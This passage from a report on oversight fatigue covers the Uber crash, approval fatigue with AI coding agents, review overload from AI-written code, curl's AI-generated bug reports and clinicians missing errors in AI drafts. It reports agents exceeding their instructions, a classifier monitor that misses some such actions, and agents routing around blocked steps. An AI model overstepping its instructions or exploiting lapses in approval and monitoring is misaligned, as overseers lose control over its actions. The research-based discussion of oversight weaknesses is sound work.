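- Two people sat in each car again, and only the one in the passenger seat used the tablet.
- A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video.
- Nobody sat in the driver's seat for more than four hours per shift, and a break was compulsory after two.
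- A new safety department, separate from the development and testing teams, took charge of training and operational safety.

The chime is probably the most important change to supervision, because it prompts the operator to look back at the road within seconds, while a manager's review can only help on later trips. But it responds only to where her eyes point, so it may not sound if she is looking at the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB said that the second operator and the camera "begin to address" the earlier lack of oversight. It did not report how often the chime sounded or whether operators became more attentive, so support for these measures comes mostly from reasoning about how they should work.

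Uber also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. This greatly reduced the harm a missed hazard could cause, but it would not have made the job more interesting. At that speed a lap takes about two and a half minutes, so an operator could complete nearly 50 before her compulsory break.

Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018 that asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a lone operator enhanced training. By November 2019, all the developers testing there had two people in each car, although the permits were voluntary. Arizona had not changed its requirements for cars with an operator inside.

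### The operator's fault and the company's

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The Board does not assign legal blame, so its order of causes does not rank the parties by responsibility.

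The case against the operator is strong. She knew the rules banned phones, had trained to respond to pedestrians in the road and was apparently rested, yet she spent a third of the drive looking down. Most people who are bored at work don't take that kind of risk at 45 mph. Describing her conduct only as a predictable result of automation would excuse too much.

But Uber had good reason to expect that an operator would use a phone, because it had already caught 18 doing so despite very little checking. It then relied on one person to notice failures without a warning, after removing her colleague and switching off a braking system that might have prevented the crash. Streetsblog reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the drivers' task would be.

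Most of the responsibility for preventing another crash falls on the company, even if the operator deserves much of the blame for this one. A more conscientious operator would probably have saved Herzberg, but a company with hundreds of operators can't count on all of them being conscientious on every trip. It can control how many people sit in each car, whether it can brake on its own and whether anyone looks at the video. Dismissing operators who break the rules may still be justified, but Uber had dismissed nine in the year before the crash and left the job largely unchanged.

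## Approving the actions of coding agents

The Uber operator had to notice failures that triggered no alert, whereas a developer who uses an AI coding agent may get hundreds of alerts a day. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search a project's files, edit them and run commands. A wrong command can delete a database or publish a password, so the agent can stop and wait for permission before it acts. Anthropic makes a widely used agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its default in March 2026 was to ask before every change to a file and every command. The exchange works roughly like this:

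1. The developer describes a task, such as repairing a login page.
2. The model proposes an action. The software around it holds the action back and shows it to the developer.
3. The developer allows it once, allows all actions of that kind from now on, or refuses.
4. The software runs the action and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next one. After a refusal, the model usually looks for another way to do the task.

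Even a small repair can take many rounds, because the agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. If each task takes 15 edits and commands, ten tasks a day produce 150 approval requests. Anthropic found that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of security decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

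Approval fatigue means approving requests with less and less attention because there are so many of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the check under time pressure. They may not have been tired. Someone who has seen 200 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and will still expect that after a break.

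Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking them, and in 31 the request contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

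### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, and 97% according to the company's August post. Neither figure measures the share of dangerous requests that users caught. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%, so a 97% approval rate could result from excellent checking or from none. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests, and suggests that they examine plans more closely. That may be true, but developers can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design.

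A better test is to plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as airports plant threats to test their screeners. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

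Approval fatigue may explain this decline, but most misses must have had another cause, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. Some may not have understood what the command did. The decline may also reflect differences between testers, because each saw only one dangerous command. If careless testers get through requests faster, they will make up more of the group that had seen 50 requests.

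Airport screeners did far better at catching planted threats, but their task is different, and they get regular practice with immediate feedback. A company could give developers the same practice by planting fake approval requests and telling them right away whether they judged each one correctly.

People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

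That is plausible, but someone who no longer gets requests can only object by interrupting, so interruptions would increase somewhat even if people watched no more closely. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), which need not involve any danger. The analysis also covers only people who had signed up in the previous five months. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time would have needed about five a day, and such heavy users may have approved more freely from the start.

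### Busy people who miss the error

For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully. Participants checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when they trusted the AI. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Some skipped careful checking deliberately, while others noticed only afterwards that they had done so.

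In the interviews, no single behaviour reliably indicated good oversight. A short instruction can come from someone who isn't thinking or from someone who knows exactly what she wants, and a long exchange may consist only of requests to fix whatever failed last.

Developers do not always check agents' actions more closely when more is at stake. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, 65 of whom worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Those 65 reported more approvals without close review than the others did for six of seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were also more likely to say that they often approved some type of action without close review (70%, against 43% of those who reported none). That difference remained after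 adjustment for how much they used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot explain these differences, but it gives little support to the idea that warning developers about the risks will make them careful.

Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks missed. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed the hidden error in 28 of the 71 attempts with a usable result. The table shows how far they got.

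| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Reviews failed most often because the reviewer checked something irrelevant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. An employer that logged only activity would have considered the reviewer diligent in 65 of the 71 tasks.

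Participants' confidence was no better a guide to whether they had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code.

Fatigue does not explain these misses well, because participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen their earlier results. The feedback may have helped, or they may have learned what kind of error to expect. Skill probably mattered too. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people.

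A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed half of the hidden errors that came right after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence at best.

### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each request uses up attention, asking a person about more actions could let more dangerous ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this idea in a simulation. The reviewer's reliability, meaning the probability that she catches a dangerous action, is

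r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is her capacity. With C = 25, she catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, and then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. At the 45th review, it is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 60%. From the 65th review on, it stays at 20%.

Software gives each action a risk score and sends the reviewer only those at or above a threshold. A dangerous action can pass because it scores below the threshold or because the reviewer is tired and approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second. The table shows the threshold that worked best for each level of reviewer capacity.

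| Capacity C | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass at that threshold | Dangerous actions that pass if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer does best when she sees 80 of the 125 actions. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with about 47 if she sees all 125.

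No people took part, and Turan assumed the decline in reliability instead of measuring it, so the result shows only what would follow if reviewers tired in this way. Turan also labelled all 125 actions alone and deliberately chose many difficult ones. As a result, two-thirds of them count as dangerous, whereas a real developer sees mostly routine requests. Which actions count as dangerous is also open to dispute. When Turan had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers, the cautious one considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87.

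The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. Under the formula, five people reviewing 25 requests each would catch every dangerous action, and so would one person who fully recovered during a break after every 25. The model therefore supports sharing the work or taking breaks as much as it supports asking for fewer approvals. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers were far from perfect even early in their sessions.

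### Fewer requests, or rules made in advance

Developers get fewer approval requests if the agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can reach only certain files and services, because commands inside it need no approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that this cuts the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%, which would turn 200 a day into 32. The best argument for a sandbox is that it limits the damage even if nobody is paying attention. But it must be set up carefully, and the developer no longer sees what happens inside. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to.

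It is less clear that people examine each request more carefully when they get fewer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. People who decided on all 18 blocked 60% of these seven. Another group decided on only ten, including all seven, because a model had already cleared the rest. This group blocked 54% of the seven, so the shorter list did not lead them to block more. However, the study took about 11 minutes, which is too short to provide much evidence about a working day.

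A third group in Yan's study set rules beforehand, when they could consider limits calmly without a half-finished task waiting for their answer. The rules covered spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and each could be "allow", "ask" or "never". This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered, but people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected, but Yan did not assign everyone at random, since later recruits all joined this group.

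People who create a rule letting an agent act without asking no longer review each action the rule allows. In Yan's study, 15 actions that users hadn't requested ran unseen under "allow" rules. Developers take larger risks with such rules. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python code to run, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing every command.

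### Looking at the finished batch

Developers can also let the agent finish and then review all its changes together. A finished change is easier to understand than a single command from the middle of the task, and most mistakes can still be fixed afterward. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The finished code doesn't show everything the agent did. An agent may have read a password or deleted data elsewhere without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who review code carefully don't always watch the agent's actions as well. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log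 of actions, and without one, a developer who reviews only finished work cannot discover these side effects. Large changes are also hard to read properly, as the next section discusses.

Approving a plan before the agent starts is another way to group decisions. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people are willing to object to them, but reviewers cannot tell from a plan where the agent will later depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

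### Software that checks first

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Edits within the project go through without a check because developers can review and undo them. Shell commands and other riskier actions go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to block them. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass re-examines those. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second pass cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer for approval.

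The best argument for this arrangement is that the classifier works as well late in a long session as at the start. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify the new default, so independent tests would be valuable. It also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because developers chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

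The classifier also did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes similar actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of earlier commands, so it may be unable to tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job it is trying to delete or made the name up. A developer who knows the project might spot a made-up name at once,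 but with auto mode on, she may never see the request. She also sees few of the classifier's mistakes, so she has little reason to keep checking it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A sensible compromise would be to let the classifier handle routine commands inside a sandbox and ask a person about every irreversible action. If 0.8% of a developer's 300 actions a day were irreversible, she would get two or three requests a day and could read each one carefully. The 0.8% figure comes from Claude's classification of many kinds of agents, so a software team would need to count its own. The insurance company from the earlier examples would gain much less. It cannot take back a letter after a customer receives it, so if an agent drafted and sent the letters, the reviewer would still face 140 approvals by late afternoon.

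## Reviewing more code and reports than a team can read

Developers are interrupted less often when software approves an agent's routine commands, but somebody still has to read the agent's code. Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before anyone merges them into the shared program. Agents make pull requests much quicker to write, but the colleague reads no faster than before.

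*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests each a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

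AI probably caused much of this increase, but not all of it. The researchers attributed a rise of about 1.5 times to AI after comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. The tools were not randomly assigned, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

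### Where the extra reading went

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the pull requests were also longer. The table converts He and colleagues' percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. The counts are approximate because the percentages and the growth in volume may not cover exactly the same months.

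| What human reviewers did | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly as expected with 1.5 times as many people. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Each person's capacity for detailed review apparently stayed about the same, and most of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review. A few people reviewed so many pull requests that they distorted the averages, but the study does not show whether they missed more problems.

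A reviewer who approves without commenting may have read closely and found nothing wrong. To check, the company would need to know how long reviewers spent reading, but the researchers only had the time between events. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, though some of that extra time was probably waiting. They also received about 9% more human comments, so reviewers did not simply approve them without checking.

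Pull requests that received a written human comment also took longer. Before AI use grew rapidly, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered, but only because more of them were merged without a written human comment.

Workload is the most obvious explanation for the thinner review, but misplaced trust in review software could have contributed. The share of pull requests checked by such software rose from about 19% to 84%, and reviewers may look less closely at code they know a program has already checked. The study did not measure trust or fatigue.

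Reviewers elsewhere also seem to examine code less closely than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on pull requests with no sign of AI use. Humans consistently reviewed about 80% of those pull requests. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-written ones, but this gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI code.

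*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of them without recording it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code had their pull requests merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, even though newcomers' work should get more scrutiny because they know the code least.

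### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly, though one might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting more defects through. The share that developers merged went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality when reviewers approve more easily.

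A revert requires three things to happen. The change has to contain a defect, the reviewer has to miss it, and someone has to notice it later and decide to undo the change. If p is the share of changes with a defect, h is the reviewers' hit rate and r is the share of missed defects that lead to a revert, then

revert rate = p(1 − h)r

Suppose that 5% of changes contain a defect, reviewers catch 60% of those, and developers later revert 10% of the defective changes that reviewers miss. The revert rate is then 0.2% of all changes. If reviewers start catching only 30% of defective changes, the revert rate should rise to 0.35%. But if developers also start reverting just under 6% of the missed ones instead of 10%, the revert rate stays at 0.2%, even though 75% more defects get through.

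There are good reasons why r might drop. Someone who never read a change is less likely to recognise it as the cause of a failure. Once other code depends on a faulty change, developers may find it easier to repair the change than to undo it. Defects also take time to surface, and much of the company's AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

Bug fixes give some reason for concern. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the researchers' model implies 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones, so they looked at what developers did in the week after merging AI-written code. These developers were more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same amount. This is reassuring,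 though the check leaves out fixes by other developers.

The review software may also have caught what people missed, in which case quality did hold up. The revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't measure the share of defects that human reviewers catch. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here measured how that share changes as the volume of AI-written code rises. A company could measure this by planting defects in pull requests and comparing catch rates in busy and quiet weeks.

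### The flood of reports at curl

The free program curl transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, so many people look for security flaws in it. The project's small security team has to assess every report that strangers send. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and works on it full time, has published detailed accounts of how AI changed this work.

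Until January 2026, curl paid rewards for confirmed vulnerabilities through a platform called HackerOne. AI made it easy to try for one. In a conference talk covered by LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg described how he had tried to discourage careless reports. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and the team ended the rewards.

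The table combines counts from ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, Stenberg's *Daniel's week* emails of 20 December 2025, 27 February 2026 and 8 August 2026, and his blog posts on security.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week in December 2025 | 12 through HackerOne | 0 |
| 16 hours in January 2026 | 7 | 0 |
| February, without rewards and on a different platform | 8 | 1 |
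| First week of August, after a month's pause | 7 | 1 |
| November, from a single AI scanner | 45 | 5 |

The drop in reports in February may not have come from ending the rewards alone, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. When it returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, the reports came back. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the rate at about double that of 2025. The reports were also much better. About 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. Ending the rewards may have driven away some careless reporters, but better AI tools arrived around the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

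Better reports made the maintainers' work harder. Maintainers can close a false report once they have disproved it, but for a real vulnerability they have to write a patch, find the version that introduced it and publish an advisory. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day. At April's confirmation rate, about one report a week would describe a new vulnerability and roughly three more would describe ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

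In a post that month called "The pressure", Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on reports and that his wife had told him for the first time that she was concerned about his hours. "There's a tsunami coming over us and all we can do is swim," he wrote. He was also worried about his teammates. He describes severe strain but does not say that it made the team judge reports less accurately.

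The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Within days, the maintainers felt relieved and could return to neglected features, according to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026). "We truly healed and re-energized," he wrote. The backlog they had feared did not appear in August, and the rate of reports was still low in the middle of the month. But on 5 September 2026, Stenberg wrote in an email that the team again had an "extensive queue", partly because it had paused its assessments to prepare a release. The break helped the maintainers, but it did not reduce the number of reports for long.

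In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the 45 reports in the last row of the table. The team judged 36 of them to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. One was simply wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were good but labelled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. The 11% confirmation rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 15% to 16%, because the team had meanwhile adopted a stricter response criterion to save work, requiring more before it counts a minor flaw as a vulnerability.

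Ignoring AI-written reports would have been a mistake, though. An Anthropic researcher had earlier used the same scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Under rare conditions, the flaw let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer.

### Who pays for each remedy

Neither the company nor curl tested its responses against a comparison group, so the evidence about those responses is mostly practical experience. The responses differ in who does the extra work and in what they might shut out.

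| Response | Who bears the cost | Valid work that may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on intake | People who need a fix or feature and have to wait | Urgent reports during a pause, and reporters who never return |
| Smaller submissions | Authors who have to divide their work | Changes that only make sense as a whole |
| Evidence from the submitter | People who submit work | Real flaws found by people who cannot reproduce them |
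| Automated first review | Users, if the software misses a defect | Sound but unusual work that the software rejects |
| More reviewers | Employers, or companies that fund the project | Whatever the new reviewers would otherwise have done |

The July pause shows that a limit on intake can give exhausted people real relief. Whether it harmed users is unknown, because attackers could have exploited flaws that nobody was allowed to report. Stenberg said this would surprise him, but he did not yet know. Customers with paid support contracts kept their service, so the risk fell on everyone else. A software company could limit how many unreviewed pull requests each developer may have open. This would deliberately slow developers down, which a company that rewards people for merged pull requests will find hard to accept.

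Smaller submissions are easier to read, but none of these studies tested whether they help reviewers catch more errors. A reviewer who gets one large change in five parts may also miss an error in how the parts fit together. Teams can also space submissions out. When the 45 scanner reports arrived together, Stenberg passed them on over several days to soften the impact on his team.

Requiring evidence shifts work from the maintainers to the person who chose to submit. *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words, and to include a program that triggers the flaw and a proposed patch. The program is especially useful because the team can run it instead of judging a long argument. But requiring one no longer keeps many people out, since an AI tool can often write it after a prompt or two. The written explanation may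 be the better test of whether the reporter understands the problem, at least while people write it themselves.

Automated review scales easily, and Stenberg finds that it often points out something worth fixing in a complicated change after people can find nothing more. He still considers human reviews much better overall, so he uses the software in addition to them. Letting people review first should also limit automation bias, like hiding the AI's marks in the Swedish breast screening trial. Letting software decide which reports people never see is riskier. The November scanner labelled 40 reports as vulnerabilities that the team did not accept, which suggests that AI is still poor at judging severity.

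Hiring more reviewers would address the shortage directly, but they cost money and need time to learn the code. The company in the study would have needed about twice as many reviewers as it had in April 2026 to bring the load on each one back to its earlier level. Stenberg has asked companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, but the July pause did not lead any new customers to sign support contracts.

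Since 26 October, curl has instead handled reports of minor and moderate flaws in public, so outsiders can help assess them and check the fixes. Stenberg acknowledges that this does not reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws. An insurance company could hardly do the same with its customers' letters. But it could make the department that generates the letters pay for the hours needed to review them, so that whoever decides to produce more must also find people to review them.

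## Clinicians checking AI drafts and losing practice

Unlike the maintainers of curl, who could refuse reports for a month, doctors can't stop their patients from writing to them. Many American clinics receive these messages through a patient portal, a secure website linked to the medical record, and doctors are often still answering them in the evening. Some clinics now have a language model draft each reply, which the doctor can send, edit or discard. More than 100 health systems use such tools, according to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* in Medical Economics.

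In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation that tested whether doctors notice errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained a serious error. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

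In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed four AI drafts that contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of these drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four doctors per draft edited the text but left the error in. A clinic that took edits as proof of careful review would have been wrong about those doctors.

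Misplaced trust is a more likely explanation for the missed errors than fatigue or the rarity of errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's drafts, while eighteen messages are too few to make for a long day of checking, and 22% of the drafts contained errors. The two missed emergencies were also hard to spot by reading the draft alone, because every sentence of advice about stomach viruses can be correct and the advice still wrong for this child. To notice that, the doctor has to work out from the parent's message what might be wrong with the child, and a fluent draft makes it look as if someone has already done so. Deciding how urgent a message is before opening the draft should help, for the same reason that the insurance reviewer should look up the deadline first.

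The sample is small, so if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. No real patients were waiting for answers in the simulation. All the doctors also worked with drafts, so the study does not show how many would have overlooked the child's diabetes when writing their own reply.

Doctors at work also use far fewer of the drafts than those in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes three live pilots in which clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of them. Errors in discarded drafts don't reach patients, so the simulation probably overstates how many faulty replies would be sent. Its estimate of how often doctors miss errors in the drafts they keep may still be accurate.

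The drafts seem to make the work feel easier without making it faster. In one of these pilots, with 162 clinicians, reading and writing times did not change, but scores for workload and exhaustion fell among those surveyed. In another, doctors spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations, which found that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Perhaps correcting a mediocre draft is less tiring than starting from an empty page, even when it takes as long.

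### AI-written visit notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record, which the doctor has to check afterwards. The insurance reviewer can check a draft against the policy, but a doctor who reads her notes in the evening may have only her memory of a dozen patients to rely on. It is probably better to check each note before the next patient comes in.

The evidence that scribes relieve doctors is reasonable, but weaker than early reports suggested. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* cites a US evaluation at several centres in which self-reported burnout fell significantly within 30 days. A month is a short time to judge burnout, and some of the relief may wear off. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a meta-analysis that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload across 14 studies, but the research was generally of low quality. It also describes a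 multisite study in which doctors spent only modestly less time on records and saw slightly more patients each week. If a clinic fills the saved time with appointments, its doctors have more notes to check.

Some of the errors are easy to catch. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists working in Dutch found that their scribe had turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). It had also written "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about cancer treatment. The second error is more dangerous because it looks like something a doctor would write.

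*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research in which about 1.5% of nearly 13,000 sentences in AI-generated notes were hallucinated, meaning that the model had made something up. That sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If a note has 40 and the errors fall independently, the chance that it contains at least one invented statement is

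1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

A doctor who signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day could expect about nine to contain something invented. The number would be lower if errors cluster in difficult consultations, as they probably do, and newer models may do better. Many of the errors would also be harmless. The same research found an omission rate of 3.5%, and omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

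In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. Like the approval rates for coding agents, this figure does not show how many of those outputs were correct. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent, but it relied on clinicians to audit random notes themselves. A clinician who misremembers a consultation when signing the note will probably misremember it again during the audit. This evidence suggests that scribes make doctors' work less tiring, but it does not establish that the signed notes are accurate.

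### Warnings that clinicians override

Software can help a tired checker by flagging the doubtful parts of a draft. Clinicians have received automatic warnings for decades, and *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research showing that they override between 49% and 96% of them. People usually blame alert fatigue, which is similar to developers' approval fatigue. The paper compares two explanations for it. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too much work and too many uninformative alerts to pick out the useful ones. Or they may become desensitised, responding less to a given alert the longer they have been seeing it.

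The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software showed them about 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and about 330,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

| Measure | Change in the rate of accepting reminders |
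|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower |
| Five percentage points more repeats (same reminder, clinician, patient and year) | 10% lower |
| 100 more visits per year | No measurable change |

If the relationship in the first row is causal, adding reminders soon stops increasing the number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets two reminders per visit and accepts 25% of them, or 0.50 per visit. With three, she accepts 17.5%, or 0.53 per visit. With four, she accepts about 12%, or 0.49. The third reminder adds almost nothing and the fourth slightly lowers the total, because each one takes attention from the rest. The median clinician in the study got 3.2 reminders per visit.

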